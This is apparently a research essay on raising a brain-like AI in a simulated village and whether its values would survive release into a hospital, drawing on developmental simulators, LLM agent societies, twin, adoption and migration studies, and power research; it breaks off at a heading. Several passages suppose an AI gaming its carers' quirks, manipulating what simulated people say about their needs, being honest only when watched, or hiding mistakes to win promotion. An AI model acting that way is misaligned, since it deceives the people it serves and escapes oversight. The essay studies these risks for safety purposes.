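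The explanations can overlap. An AI might learn that honesty is rewarded in villages but not in hospitals. This is a revaluation limited to one place, and in the table it would look just like suppression. Its makers would then have to test it somewhere unlike both, such as a school, to find out which of the two lessons it would apply elsewhere.

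## Whether simulated caregivers can raise a social mind

Keeping an AI's early values is worthwhile only if its childhood gave it good ones, which depends largely on who raised it. Real people would be the obvious choice, but they are much slower than a brain-like AI might be. Byrnes estimates that such an AI might run about 1,000 times as fast as a brain, but warns that the true figure could be much lower or higher. Computer chips work roughly ten million times as fast as neurons, so the AI could reach that speed even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running things in parallel. At 1,000 times the speed of a brain, 20 years of experience, or about 175,000 hours, would take 175 hours, a little over a week, but time spent with real people could not be sped up.

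### The price of human company

If people spend a total of *H* hours with the AI, and its makers divide those hours equally among *k* copies of it, the childhood takes about

175 + *H*/*k* hours.

| Hours with people | One copy | Ten copies | A hundred copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1,000 | 49 days | 11 days | 8 days |
| 5,000 | 216 days | 28 days | 9 days |

These figures assume that carers work in shifts around the clock. A single carer on a 40-hour week would need almost two and a half years to provide 5,000 hours, which is less than 3% of a 20-year childhood. Developers may also need many attempts. Twenty attempts in a row would take five months without people, but nearly twelve years if each used one copy and included 5,000 hours with people.

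Running copies of the AI in parallel saves time, but the makers still have to pay people for every hour of conversation, and they have to merge what the copies learn. Byrnes thinks that merging ten separate conversations might teach an AI almost as much as having them one after another, especially if they covered different topics. That is plausible for learning facts but less so for forming a friendship, where the tenth conversation depends on the first nine. If a hundred copies split 1,000 hours of conversation evenly, no copy would spend more than ten hours with any one person. The makers would also have to slow the AI down for these conversations, or a two-second pause would feel to it like half an hour.

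Most of the AI's company would therefore have to be something other than live people:

| Company | Keeps up with a fast AI | Reacts to what the AI does | Has needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted caregivers | Yes | Only as programmers specified | Only simple ones that programmers add |
| Other learning agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they have drives |
| Language models playing people | Partly | Yes | Only if the prompt or the world's rules supply them |
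| Recorded video | Yes, if played fast | No | Yes, but the AI cannot meet them |

### Mothers written by programmers

Balogh's mother network and Mikolov's Teacher handled only a few kinds of situation. Pothula, Mondol and colleagues (2020), in *SEDRo*, set out to simulate a whole infancy, from the womb to twelve months. Their baby agent has 2,110 touch sensors, near-sighted eyes, muscles that strengthen as it grows, and a stomach that gradually empties. Mondol, Pothula and Park (2020), in *Modeling Social Interaction for Baby in Simulated Environment for Developmental Robotics*, explain that a hungry baby has to cry before a mother character walks over and feeds it. The mother also holds up toys and names them, in speech that reaches the baby one letter at a time.

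The environment gives no rewards, so whoever designs the baby's brain has to write a reward system that makes a full stomach feel good, much as Byrnes's programmers would write a reward function. The mother follows a behaviour tree, the kind of branching rules that control characters in video games. Park (2021), in *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, considered human carers instead but judged that they would cost too much and make the experiment impossible to repeat exactly.

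SEDRo stops at the first birthday because a mother's behavior becomes too hard to script at about that age. Until then she does most of the talking, but afterwards the child answers back, and Pothula and colleagues consider it intractable to program a mother for every situation. Their papers describe an unfinished environment and the tests it would use, such as whether the baby sees a rod passing behind a box as one object or two. They don't report raising a simulated baby in it. Even if SEDRo were finished, it would end before the age at which children learn to share, keep a promise or forgive somebody.

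A newer simulator has a more realistic body but a less responsive caregiver. In *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026) recorded an actor holding and stroking a newborn-sized doll in eight scenes of up to 40 seconds, then replayed her movements with a simulated infant. To check the infant's sense of touch, they covered the actor in skin-safe paint and compared the marks she left on the doll with the simulated contacts. Most of the touched areas matched, though the simulation missed contacts on the head. But the infant is limp and the caregiver's movements are fixed, so she would not respond if it cried.

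Even a simple script teaches better if it reacts to the learner. *Less is More* (2025) describes a robot that learned to point at objects faster when its caregiver accepted vague pointing at first and became stricter with each success than when the caregiver was strict throughout. In related work on language, it mattered a great deal whether the caregiver responded promptly and based its responses on what the robot had done.

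Scripted companions can also teach a social skill that later works with people. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), DeepMind trained agents to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. A scripted expert knew the order but sometimes disappeared partway through, so agents did best by following the expert and remembering the route. In later tests, the trained agent followed human players through unfamiliar worlds and repeated their routes after they had gone. Each world had two equally good routes, and the agent consistently took the one the player had shown it, so it must have learned the route from the player.

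This is good evidence that the ability to learn from others can carry over from scripts to people, but it doesn't show that concern for others can. The agent followed the expert because doing so increased its reward, which didn't depend on how the expert fared.

### Learning by watching

Byrnes suspects that an AI could do without most live conversation. He thinks people learn social behaviour mainly by watching others, and that interaction may be "the icing on the cake". He cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that deliberate teaching is rare in most cultures and, where it occurs, serves mostly to keep children under control. Children watch actively, choosing whom to watch, guessing what that person will do next and later practising what they saw. An AI could do the same with online videos played at high speed.

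Video has two advantages over a simulated village. The people in it are real, so their skin bruises and they lie convincingly. And people can label a video once and reuse the labels for every AI that watches it. They might mark which characters are happy, so that the AI gets a reward for paying attention to them, or which ones deserve admiration. Byrnes thinks people tend to imitate those they admire and adopt their values. An AI's makers might be able to decide whom it admires, which parents can't do with a teenager.

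Byrnes doesn't know whether any of this would work, and he doesn't think developers can leave out interaction entirely. One reason to agree is that the AI can't change what happens in the film. It could watch a nurse comfort patients a thousand times and never find out what happens when its own attempt to comfort somebody makes them cry harder. The children Lancy describes live among the people they watch, who scold them, feed them and laugh at their mistakes. An AI that only watched might learn very well how kind people behave, but it would never have been responsible for anybody.

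### Language models as neighbours

Language models can hold a conversation, and some can already act in virtual worlds. *SIMA 2* (2025) presents an agent built on Google's Gemini that talks with its user, reasons about goals and comes much closer than its predecessor to human performance across a range of games. A society of such agents could supply neighbours and teachers as well as a mother, but they would have trouble keeping up with a fast simulation. People speak about two and a half words a second, so an agent in a world running 1,000 times as fast would need to produce 2,500 words every second, far more than a language model usually writes in a whole conversation.

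Researchers already use large models to teach small ones. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) added a track for learning from a teacher to a competition in training language models on limited data. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a small model practised telling stories, with rewards from a teacher model. It became better at keeping track of characters and objects, and most of its other language skills stayed the same. Telling the large model how a caregiver behaves also seems to help. In early trials for *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025), small models often failed to answer a prompt directly, and their conversations with large models improved when the large models were given these instructions.

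Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, compared thousands of conversations between children and adults written by GPT-4 with transcripts of real ones. The vocabulary was similar, but the grammar was not:

| Share of utterances | Real talk with children over 3 | Written by GPT-4 for a child of 5 | Written by a small model trained on real transcripts |
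|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | 39.3% | 5.0% | 39.4% |
| Commands | 8.7% | 0.9% | 10.9% |
| Sentences with two or more predicates | 14.4% | 66.2% | 8.6% |

GPT-4's speakers also stuck much more closely to what the other had just said. An AI that grew up among them would expect people to finish their sentences, but patients in pain often don't. The last column suggests that this fault is fairly easy to fix, since a model with only 4 billion parameters came close to real speech after training on about 5% of the available data. That result is preliminary, and it covers only how a mother talks, which is much easier to imitate than looking after a child.

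### How closely simulated people match real ones

The best simulations of individuals now predict their opinions quite accurately. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and surveyed them. They then had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study, answer other questions as each person would. The model matched 72.8% of their answers to a general social survey, while the participants matched only 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later. Given only demographic facts such as age and politics, the model matched 60.4%.

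The extra information did not help with games played for real money, where people decide how much to share or whom to trust. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.21 when people repeated the games themselves. The simulated players remained more coldly rational than the real ones. This is a worse failing than getting people's politics wrong if an AI is supposed to learn generosity from its simulated neighbours.

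Other studies found less individuality in simulated people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of people from their answers to more than 500 questions and tested them on 164 new outcomes. The copies were 74.8% accurate, compared with 73.4% for the same model without any information about the person and 62.9% for random answers. The correlation between the copies' answers and the real people's averaged only 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise concludes that simulated answers can have a low average error even when they stay close to the population's average.

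The simulated people also varied too little. If rudeness follows a bell curve, about one real person in 44 is more than two standard deviations ruder than average. If simulated villagers vary half as much, only about one in 32,000 is that rude. The AI would almost certainly never meet such a person in its village, but it could meet several a week in a hospital. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) adds that training on human feedback makes models' answers too sanitised, so they under-represent people's prejudices. An AI would learn little about tolerating difference from neighbours who were all reasonable and much alike.

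Another problem is that a simulated society can behave like a human one at first and become less human over time. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve models through classic experiments. In one, four players each receive 20 points a round for ten rounds and can put some into a common pool. Each point contributed leaves the giver 0.6 points worse off but earns the group 1.6. People typically give about half at first and less in later rounds. Eight of the eleven models tested in this game made first contributions close to the human figure, but none matched it by the end. Over twenty simulated years, a village could drift much further from human behaviour.

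The choice of model can matter more than the rules. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) put ten agents in each of five identical towns for 15 days, with the same laws against theft, violence and arson. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played all ten agents, they survived and committed no crimes. With Grok 4.1 Fast, violence and arson spread and all the agents were dead within four days. With Gemini 3 Flash, all ten survived, but crime was constant. The GPT-5-mini agents died without casting a vote. Three agents survived in the town that mixed the four models. Newer models might do better, but the makers would in effect choose their AI's culture by choosing the model that plays its neighbours.

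The peaceful town might not be the best place to grow up, because a child there would rarely see people disagree and stay friends. Its residents cast 98% of their votes for whatever was proposed. Residents of the mixed town did disagree, but most of them died.

### What care has to contain

Research on deprivation suggests which parts of care a simulation can't leave out. In the late 1950s the psychologist Harry Harlow separated newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave each one two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. Even when only the wire mother supplied milk, the infants spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. But the cloth mother wasn't enough, since many monkeys raised this way could not mate normally as adults, and some females ignored or attacked their young. Infants with a cloth mother did much better if they also played with other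 young monkeys for about 20 minutes a day.

A scripted caregiver is more like Harlow's cloth mother than a real monkey mother, so his results are discouraging for raising an AI with scripts alone. They are more encouraging for raising it alongside other learning agents, since infant playmates made up for much of the lack of a mother. But monkeys are born with a need to cling and play, and an AI would have such needs only if its makers built them in.

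The best evidence in humans comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001. Romanian institutions then had about twelve children to each caregiver, according to *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes rigid schedules, long periods alone and very little engagement from staff in many such institutions. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions at an average age of 22 months. They drew names from a hat to decide who would go to trained foster families and who would stay in ordinary care. Another 72 children who had always lived with their own families served as a comparison.

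Foster care improved the children's cognitive scores, but *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* notes that they remained well below the comparison group. Earlier placement seemed to help more. In 2007, Charles Nelson and colleagues reported average developmental scores at 42 months of about 94 for children placed before 18 months and about 80 for those placed after 30 months. The comparison group averaged 103. Children were chosen for foster care at random, but their age at placement was not randomized, and the older children had also spent longer in institutions. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* points out that it is hard to separate the effect of age at placement from that of time spent in an institution.

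When the children were 12, the researchers asked parents and carers about callous and unemotional traits, such as indifference to other people's feelings. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that average scores did not differ significantly between the foster care and ordinary care groups, but children who had stayed in ordinary care were 7.2 times as likely to exceed the threshold for concern. In boys, part of the benefit of foster care seemed to come from how well carers had responded to their distress at 42 months, but the carers' warmth did not explain this benefit.

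If the same were true of an AI, a simulated mother who noticed and responded to its distress would matter more than one who smiled a lot. SEDRo's mother already does this for hunger. The makers would also need to check individual copies, because a hundred copies could have a normal average for kindness while a few were callous. But the finding about responsiveness comes from a statistical analysis of which children benefited, since the researchers did not assign carers to be responsive or warm. Evidence that children suffer without responsive care also does not show that a responsive program would be enough.

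A second group of Romanian children suggests that brief deprivation may do little lasting harm. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* describes a study of 165 children adopted after between a few months and three and a half years of deprivation. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that those with less than six months were largely unaffected, while problems rose sharply beyond that point. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* links therapy and special education in childhood to better recovery, however long the deprivation had lasted. An AI that copied the timing of human development might therefore need its best carers early, which is fortunate because infancy is the easiest part of childhood to script.

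### Learning the script instead of the person

An AI can learn which actions reliably get what it wants from its simulated carers. In SEDRo, crying brings food even when a real mother would be exhausted. In a simulated village, the AI might find that apologizing always ends a quarrel, and come to value the apology more than repairing the harm. Language models are less predictable, but they have quirks too. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of two options, without changing the game, cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A fast learner with millions of conversations would probably find many such quirks, and might learn that phrasing a request well works better than being kind.

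Developers could vary the villagers' quirks, as they vary friction in a robot simulator. If different models played the villagers, and their quirks changed from day to day, no single trick would keep working, and actually helping would work more often. But this fails if all the models share a quirk, such as forgiving too easily.

A harder problem is that villagers may not need anything. When a language model plays a hungry man, his hunger comes only from the prompt, and he may stop complaining if the AI persuades him that he has eaten. The AI would then learn to change what people say about their needs. The makers could prevent this by making hunger part of the simulation's rules, so that talk can't alter it. In *Emergence World*, agents who run out of energy die, and a ledger shows whether an agent who claims to have no credits is lying. Akkil and colleagues found such lies, which would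 give an AI useful practice at recognizing when people are hiding something. The ledger could also show whether the AI had helped or had only been told that it had, but the hospital will have no such record of pain.

### Villagers who could suffer

The most convincing way to give a villager needs is to make it another brain-like AI with its own drives. It would react to kindness and neglect for much the same reasons as a person. It might also feel them, since Byrnes expects brain-like AIs to be conscious whether their makers intend it or not. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* already raises the ethics of "playing God with arguably conscious entities" for simpler agents. It describes Project Sid, in which Robert Yang's company put 1,000 agents based on language models into Minecraft.

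An AI can't learn to comfort the sick in a village where nobody falls ill. But if the villagers can suffer, the makers would be causing illness and grief to teach the AI compassion. Twenty attempts, each with a hundred villagers living for 20 simulated years, would add up to 40,000 years of life, much of it arranged for the AI's benefit. The makers would also have to decide what to do with the villagers when each attempt ended.

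They might try to avoid this by using rich minds for happy scenes and simple scripts for suffering ones. But everyone the AI saw in pain would then be less lifelike than everyone else, so it could learn to treat distress as a sign that no mind is present. That mistake would be dangerous, because the AI might exclude people who are suffering from its moral concern.

Human actors are a better choice for those scenes. An actor can agree to play a dying patient, can interrupt or lose their temper, and can go home afterwards. If a hundred copies of the AI split 1,000 hours of such scenes between them, its childhood would take only ten hours longer. But a perceptive AI might notice that the actors are not really dying.

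## What people keep after leaving a sheltered upbringing

Researchers have followed some people for decades as they left the homes and communities that raised them. These studies measure how much of an early upbringing remains once somebody lives among different people and under different rules, although nobody in them has been through anything like an AI's move from a simulated village to a real hospital.

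### What twins and adopted children show

Comparing parents with their children can't show what an upbringing does, because most parents also pass on their genes. Twin studies get round this. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people, but both kinds of twins grow up together. Let *G* be the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes, and *S* the share that comes from anything siblings have in common, such as their parents' income or religion. If genetic effects simply add up, the correlations between twins are

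*r*(identical) = *G* + *S* and *r*(fraternal) = ½*G* + *S*,

which gives *S* = 2*r*(fraternal) − *r*(identical). If identical twins correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.25, genes account for half the variation and the shared upbringing for none. If fraternal twins correlated at 0.40 instead, upbringing would account for 30%. Whatever is left over is called the non-shared environment. As *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* points out, this also includes measurement error and random events in the body. Adoption studies are simpler: they ask whether unrelated children who grow up in the same home become alike.

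In personality, they mostly don't. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, conclude that genes account for about 30–60% of the variation and that a shared upbringing typically has no effect. One of the traits they cover is agreeableness, which includes compassion. *Nuanced HEXACO* analyses a questionnaire that also measures honesty, one question at a time. The median estimate for shared upbringing was zero in Croatia, Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom, although it reached 31% for some questions. Personality is unusual in this respect. Across nearly 18,000 human traits of all kinds, the average was 17%, according to *Missing compared to what?*

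Compassion and honesty are among the values an AI's makers would most want to last, so these results seem bad for anyone relying on a good childhood. In *Heritability*, Byrnes (2025) draws a similar lesson about people. He thinks that within the normal range of middle-class families, parents' choices have little or no effect on what kind of adult a child becomes. In his view, children decide for themselves whom to admire and which habits to keep.

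### How much the zero proves

A common objection is that parents treat their children differently. Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* explains that only influences that make siblings more alike count as shared, so parents could matter a great deal and the estimated shared influence would still be zero. Byrnes replies that a patient parent is probably patient with all the children, and a drunken parent neglects more than one child. If a parent's patience had large effects that lasted into adulthood, siblings should still resemble each other somewhat. This is a good answer when parenting affects every child in the same way, but it doesn't cover a strict rule that steadies one child and makes another anxious.

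The geneticist Sasha Gusev raises a related problem in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*. If a home affects children differently depending on their genes, twin studies count the effect as genetic. Turkheimer accepts in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that twin studies almost certainly overestimated the influence of genes, and he puts average heritability across traits at around 0.3. But the variation no longer attributed to genes could come from the non-shared environment rather than from parents.

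Genes that work in combination can also hide the effect of upbringing. Fraternal twins share half their genes but only about a quarter of their pairs of genes. Suppose single genes account for 20% of the variation in a trait, pairs of genes for another 20% and upbringing for 10%. Identical twins would then correlate at 0.50, and fraternal twins at 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25. The formula would put the effect of upbringing at zero instead of 10%. Byrnes thinks such combinations matter a lot for personality, so he relies more on adoption studies, which don't have this problem and also usually find that upbringing has little effect.

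Upbringing can have a useful effect even if it explains little of the variation between people. If it accounts for 4%, a child whose home is one standard deviation better than average for some trait ends up √0.04 = 0.2 standard deviations higher on that trait, which moves an average child from the 50th percentile to the 58th. An AI's makers might be able to provide a home three standard deviations better than average, and if the effect grew in proportion, the child would reach the 73rd percentile. Studies of ordinary families can't show whether it would. Byrnes himself accepts that twin and adoption studies provide almost no evidence about styles of upbringing that hardly any parent has tried, which include a childhood in a simulation. Extreme deprivation, as in the Romanian institutions, does have lasting effects.

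One reader of *Heritability* suggested how childhood events could matter without showing up in the figures. When the reader was small, older children made up a man who kidnapped children in the neighbourhood. Most of the other children probably forgot the story, but the reader begged to move house and later traced some adult anxiety to it. An anxious child in another neighbourhood would probably have found something else to fear. If an AI's drives worked like this, its makers could keep every frightening event they had thought of out of the village and still get a fearful adult.

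### Where the home leaves a mark

Byrnes says adults do tend to stay in the religion they grew up in, at least nominally, and often in the same political party. He thinks of these as defaults, where people join a side early and then find a place within it that suits them. Upbringing also makes people aware of options they might never have found otherwise. An average American has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of living in Churubusco, Indiana, but someone who grew up there is much more likely to live there, even after moving away, because they know what life there is like.

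Sheltering works only for options that are hard to discover. By adulthood a person has had about 200,000 hours of experience and, Byrnes argues, has certainly tried being dishonest, antisocial and vain. They kept the behaviors they liked, whether or not their parents approved. An AI in a hospital would likewise discover lying on its own, even if it had grown up among honest people.

The evidence on politics is mixed. *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes* (2009) reports that family had an important influence during adolescence, and that a sizeable genetic influence appeared in the early twenties among people who had left home. That fits Byrnes's account well. But *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (Willoughby et al., 2021), a study of 394 adoptive and biological families with children over 30, found that parents had a non-genetic influence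 on most of seven attitudes, especially political orientation and egalitarianism. The result for political orientation conflicts with earlier work Byrnes cites, in which upbringing strongly affected people's party but not how liberal or conservative they were. The adoption study is the better test, since adoptive parents pass on no genes, but it is only one sample. The study suggests that views about fairness depend more on the home than compassion does.

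### When the community enforces the value

Few children in rich countries grow up as sheltered as Amish children. Their schooling ends after the eighth grade, and in their late teens or early twenties they choose whether to be baptised into the church. About 85% join. This is only weak evidence that their beliefs would last elsewhere, because those who join stay in the community. Shunning also makes it harder to leave after baptism.

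Differences between Amish groups suggest that the community's rules are a large part of why children stay. In the settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, the strict Andy Weaver group has kept about 97% of its children, the Old Order about 86% and the more permissive New Order about 60%. The New Order loses the largest share even though it emphasises personal faith more than the other groups do. Many former Amish join Mennonite or evangelical churches, so they give up the rules about cars and clothing but keep much of the religion.

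Retention rates among Orthodox Jews are hard to interpret. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 83% of American Jews under 30 who had grown up Orthodox were still Orthodox, compared with only 22% of those aged 65 or over. People may keep leaving throughout life, in which case a sheltered upbringing only delays the change and the younger group will shrink too. Or the older group may have grown up when Orthodox communities were less enclosed and it was easier to drift away, in which case a sheltered upbringing does keep people Orthodox if it is sheltered enough. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

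People who leave may keep reactions they no longer endorse. The sociologist Lynn Davidman interviewed 40 former Hasidic Jews for a book published in 2015. Many described breaking a rule about food or dress for the first time as a frightening physical act, even though they no longer believed in the rule. This fits the earlier suggestion that dislikes learned in childhood outlast enthusiasms. But the fear didn't stop them from leaving, and most of them broke the rule again.

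For an AI raised in a simulated village, the equivalent question is whether it told the truth because it wanted people to know the truth or because the neighbours gossiped about liars. Either motive would make it honest in the village, but only the first would do much to keep it honest on a hospital night shift where nobody compares what it has told them.

### When the surroundings change

People who leave a community usually differed from those who stay even before they left. Suppose some children in a strict community doubt its teachings at 15, and all of them later leave while everyone else stays. A survey at 25 would find that the leavers don't believe and the stayers do, though nobody had changed their mind in ten years. An AI's makers would release it whether or not it had doubts, so the most useful human cases are those in which chance or a government moved people or changed the world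 around them.

The best-known study of a changed environment followed people for an unusually long time, though it doesn't meet this standard. In the 1930s, Bennington College in Vermont took the daughters of mostly wealthy, conservative families, and its teachers were mostly liberal. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb asked the students whom they supported in the 1936 presidential election. Support for the Republican, Alf Landon, was 62% among first-year students, 43% among second-year students and 15% among third- and fourth-year students.

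Researchers followed up with many of the same women decades later. In 1960 about 60% of them preferred the Democrat, John F. Kennedy. In 1984 about 73% preferred Walter Mondale, also a Democrat, compared with roughly a quarter of women of similar age and education. The politics that had replaced their families' views within about three years at college had therefore lasted nearly fifty. Their later surroundings helped, since women with liberal husbands and friends were more likely to stay liberal. But the women had partly chosen those surroundings, as we would expect if early values influence what people experience next.

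The women, or their parents, had also chosen Bennington, whereas the draft lottery that the United States held in December 1969 assigned young men their risk of being drafted for the Vietnam War at random. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker (2011) compared men whose birthdays had drawn low numbers, which put them at risk, with men whose numbers made them safe. Those at risk became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to abandon the party they had supported as teenagers. Traces of the difference remained in the 1990s, long after the draft had ended. Neither side's view fully explains this. An adult experience overrode a default from home, but the new attitude outlasted the danger that had caused it, so these men were not simply adjusting to whatever currently suited them.

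Bruce Sacerdote (2007) studied Korean children whom an adoption agency had placed with American families effectively at random, which came close to an experiment on upbringing. Having a mother with a college degree raised an adopted child's chance of getting one by 7 percentage points, compared with 26 for a biological child. But adopted children picked up their parents' drinking and smoking as strongly as biological children did. Children see both habits every day at home, and anyone can try them.

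### East Germany after the Wall

German reunification changed the society in which about 16 million people lived, though most of them stayed where they were. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did. The difference was greater among older people, who had lived under communism for longer, which is good evidence that living under it had shaped their views. The two groups were growing more alike, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that their views would fully converge in one to two generations.

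The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, repeated the same questions in 2017, including whether the state should be mainly responsible for people's financial security when they are ill. The middle column below gives the gap between East and West in percentage points. The last column projects the gap from its early pace of change, using the simple revaluation formula, in which a fixed fraction of the gap closes in each period.

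| Year | Measured gap | Gap if the early pace had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| 2002 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 2017 | 9.8 | 2.9 |

More than a third of the gap closed in five years, then it barely changed. At the pace of 2002 to 2017, the rest would take another 98 years to close. The gaps on some other questions would take even longer, but the gap on support for the unemployed was on course to close by 2025.

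Most of the later change came from younger people replacing older ones. On support for the unemployed, the East-West gap shrank by 6.8 points between 2002 and 2017 in the full survey, but by only 0.5 among people who had answered every time. Some of the attitude also passed to the next generation. Germans born in the 1990s were more likely to favour the state on two of the five questions if they had an East German parent, but being born in the East made no clear difference.

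Higher unemployment in the East explains part of the gap. Taking it into account reduces the estimated effect of an East German past in 1997 by about a quarter to a third. People with good reason to want help from the state may be responding to their current circumstances rather than their past. There are also no data for the first seven years after reunification, when attitudes may have changed fastest, because nobody asked these questions before 1997.

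### Immigrants and their children

Immigrants choose to move, but they come from many countries, so researchers can compare them with one another. Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal (2011) found that immigrants in Europe favour redistributing income more if they were born in countries where people favour it more. This effect was as large as the effect of their own income, appeared weaker in immigrants who had assimilated more, and persisted strongly in immigrants' children. Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart (2012) found that the social values of Muslim migrants to Western countries fell roughly midway between those of the country they left and the country they moved to.

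Midway is an average over values that change at different speeds. Francesco Giavazzi, Ivan Petkov and Fabio Schiantarelli (2019) followed the descendants of European immigrants to the United States over several generations. Personal religious beliefs, political orientation and some moral and family values moved toward the American norm very slowly. Frequency of religious practice and attitudes to cooperation, redistribution and children's independence moved toward it fairly quickly. Because a congregation can see practice but not belief, one would expect practice to change faster once the old community was gone if that community had been enforcing the religion.

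### How a released AI would differ

A person who leaves a strict community can often find others who have left, or go back. Immigrants settle near one another, marry within the group and raise children who speak the old language. An AI could return to its simulated village only if its makers kept the simulation running. But they could release a hundred copies that grew up there, so it might still have company. If the copies talked to one another, they might keep up each other's standards, as people in an immigrant neighbourhood do. Their values might also drift together, with nobody outside the group to notice.

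Moving from the simulation to the real world would be a much larger change than any in these studies. East Germans kept their language, families and bodies when their government fell, whereas the AI would lose everyone it had ever known and learn that computers exist. Human evidence gives little idea of how well the effects of an upbringing would last through such a change.

Speed may be the most important difference. A person awake for 16 hours a day gets about 29,000 hours of experience in five years, which is how long the East German gap took to close by over a third. A hundred copies of an AI, working day and night and pooling what they learned, would get as much in 12 days. If attitudes change with hours of experience, the fast part of the change could be over before the AI's makers had finished their first review. The change would take longer if attitudes depend on events that come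 at their own pace, such as losing a job or growing old.

Among people, the slow part of the adjustment came mostly from deaths and births. A single AI that keeps running has neither, so it might never go through that part. It might indefinitely keep whatever beliefs remained after the first rapid adjustment, and it might pass them on to any successor it helped to train.

### Which view the evidence favours

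The answer depends on the value:

| What the AI might bring from the village | Closest human evidence | What mostly decides whether it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion and honesty | Personality of twins and adopted children | Innate drives and later experience |
| Loyalty to a group | Religious affiliation and party | Upbringing |
| Views on what people owe each other | East Germans, immigrants, Bennington students | Upbringing and later experience, in stages |
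| Rules it obeyed because the villagers enforced them | Amish groups, attendance at services | The new community |
| Practices it would not have thought of itself | Unusual hobbies and places to live | Upbringing |

Byrnes has the stronger argument about compassion and honesty, the values that matter most on the ward, though only for childhoods within the ordinary human range. A defender of upbringing can cite loyalty, but loyalty to the village could do harm if it made the AI see patients as outsiders. The last row is more useful to the makers, who could teach the AI to ask a colleague to check its plan before it does anything irreversible. The AI might never have thought of this alone. Once taught, it would at least know the option existed, but it would keep asking only if it found some reward in doing so.

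The third row doesn't fully support either side. The East German gap closed quickly at first, which would not have happened if people were fixed by the time they grew up, but it would be nearly gone by now if early experience faded at a steady rate. The Bennington and draft lottery studies suggest that such views are easiest to change in early adulthood. If a brain-like AI had a similar period, its makers would do better to keep it in the village until the period was over, or to let it meet real people while the makers could still watch what it learned from them.

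Cannell's plan relies on one mind's character predicting the character of another with the same design, so it needs a different kind of evidence. Identical twins are the closest human equivalent. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* describes an early twin study by John Loehlin and Robert Nichols, which found that the environment accounted for at least half of the variation in personality, but that twins shared almost none of these environmental influences. If identical twins correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation among people with the same genes and the same home is still √0.5, or about 71%, of the whole population's. Some of that is measurement error, and software copies would start out more alike than twins do. Even so, fifty kind agents in the simbox would be evidence about how agents with that design behave on average, and the hospital would be getting a new agent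 that could differ from that average.

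## Whether power, wealth and freedom from oversight change motives

The people in those studies moved to new homes and countries, but few of them gained much power over others, as the released AI probably would. In the village, it was one neighbour among many, and if it lied or took more than its share, somebody was likely to notice and stop helping it. At the hospital, it might control the drugs, handle large sums of money and know more medicine than anyone who could check its work.

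### Change, revelation and selection

When powerful people behave badly, power may have changed what they want, or it may have let them act on motives they always had. People with bad motives may also be more likely to gain power, because they want it more or are better at getting it.

A simple rule helps to separate these claims. Suppose somebody breaks a rule whenever

*B* > *c* + *qF*,

where *B* is the gain from breaking it, *q* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the cost of being caught, and *c* is how much they would dislike breaking the rule even if nobody ever found out. Power usually raises *B* and lowers *q*. If it does nothing else, it only reveals motives. It changes them if it lowers *c*. Under selection, the people who reach the top had a low *c* to begin with.

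Researchers can rule out selection by handing out power at random. Medical Xpress (2013) describes a study that randomly assigned about 300 Colorado students to be managers or assistants in a mock hiring task. One of the researchers said the result would therefore reflect power itself rather than the sort of people who are driven to take it. It is harder to tell whether power changes people's motives or reveals motives they already had. Researchers would have to offer people the same temptation, with the same chance of being caught, before they gained power and again after they lost it. If *c* had fallen, they would behave worse after losing power than they did before gaining it.

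There is some direct evidence of selection. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland (2007) advertised for volunteers for a psychological study, and in some of the advertisements they described it as a study of prison life. People who answered those advertisements scored higher on aggression and lower on empathy than people who answered the others. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) found that Indian students who cheated in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs, while Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found that in Denmark more honest students were more likely to want them. The kind of people a job attracts seems to depend on what they expect to get away with in it.

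Selection could affect which AIs gain power even if none of them wanted it. If a hospital had a hundred copies of an AI and promoted whichever had the best record, the hospital might promote one that hid its mistakes.

### Experiments that hand out power

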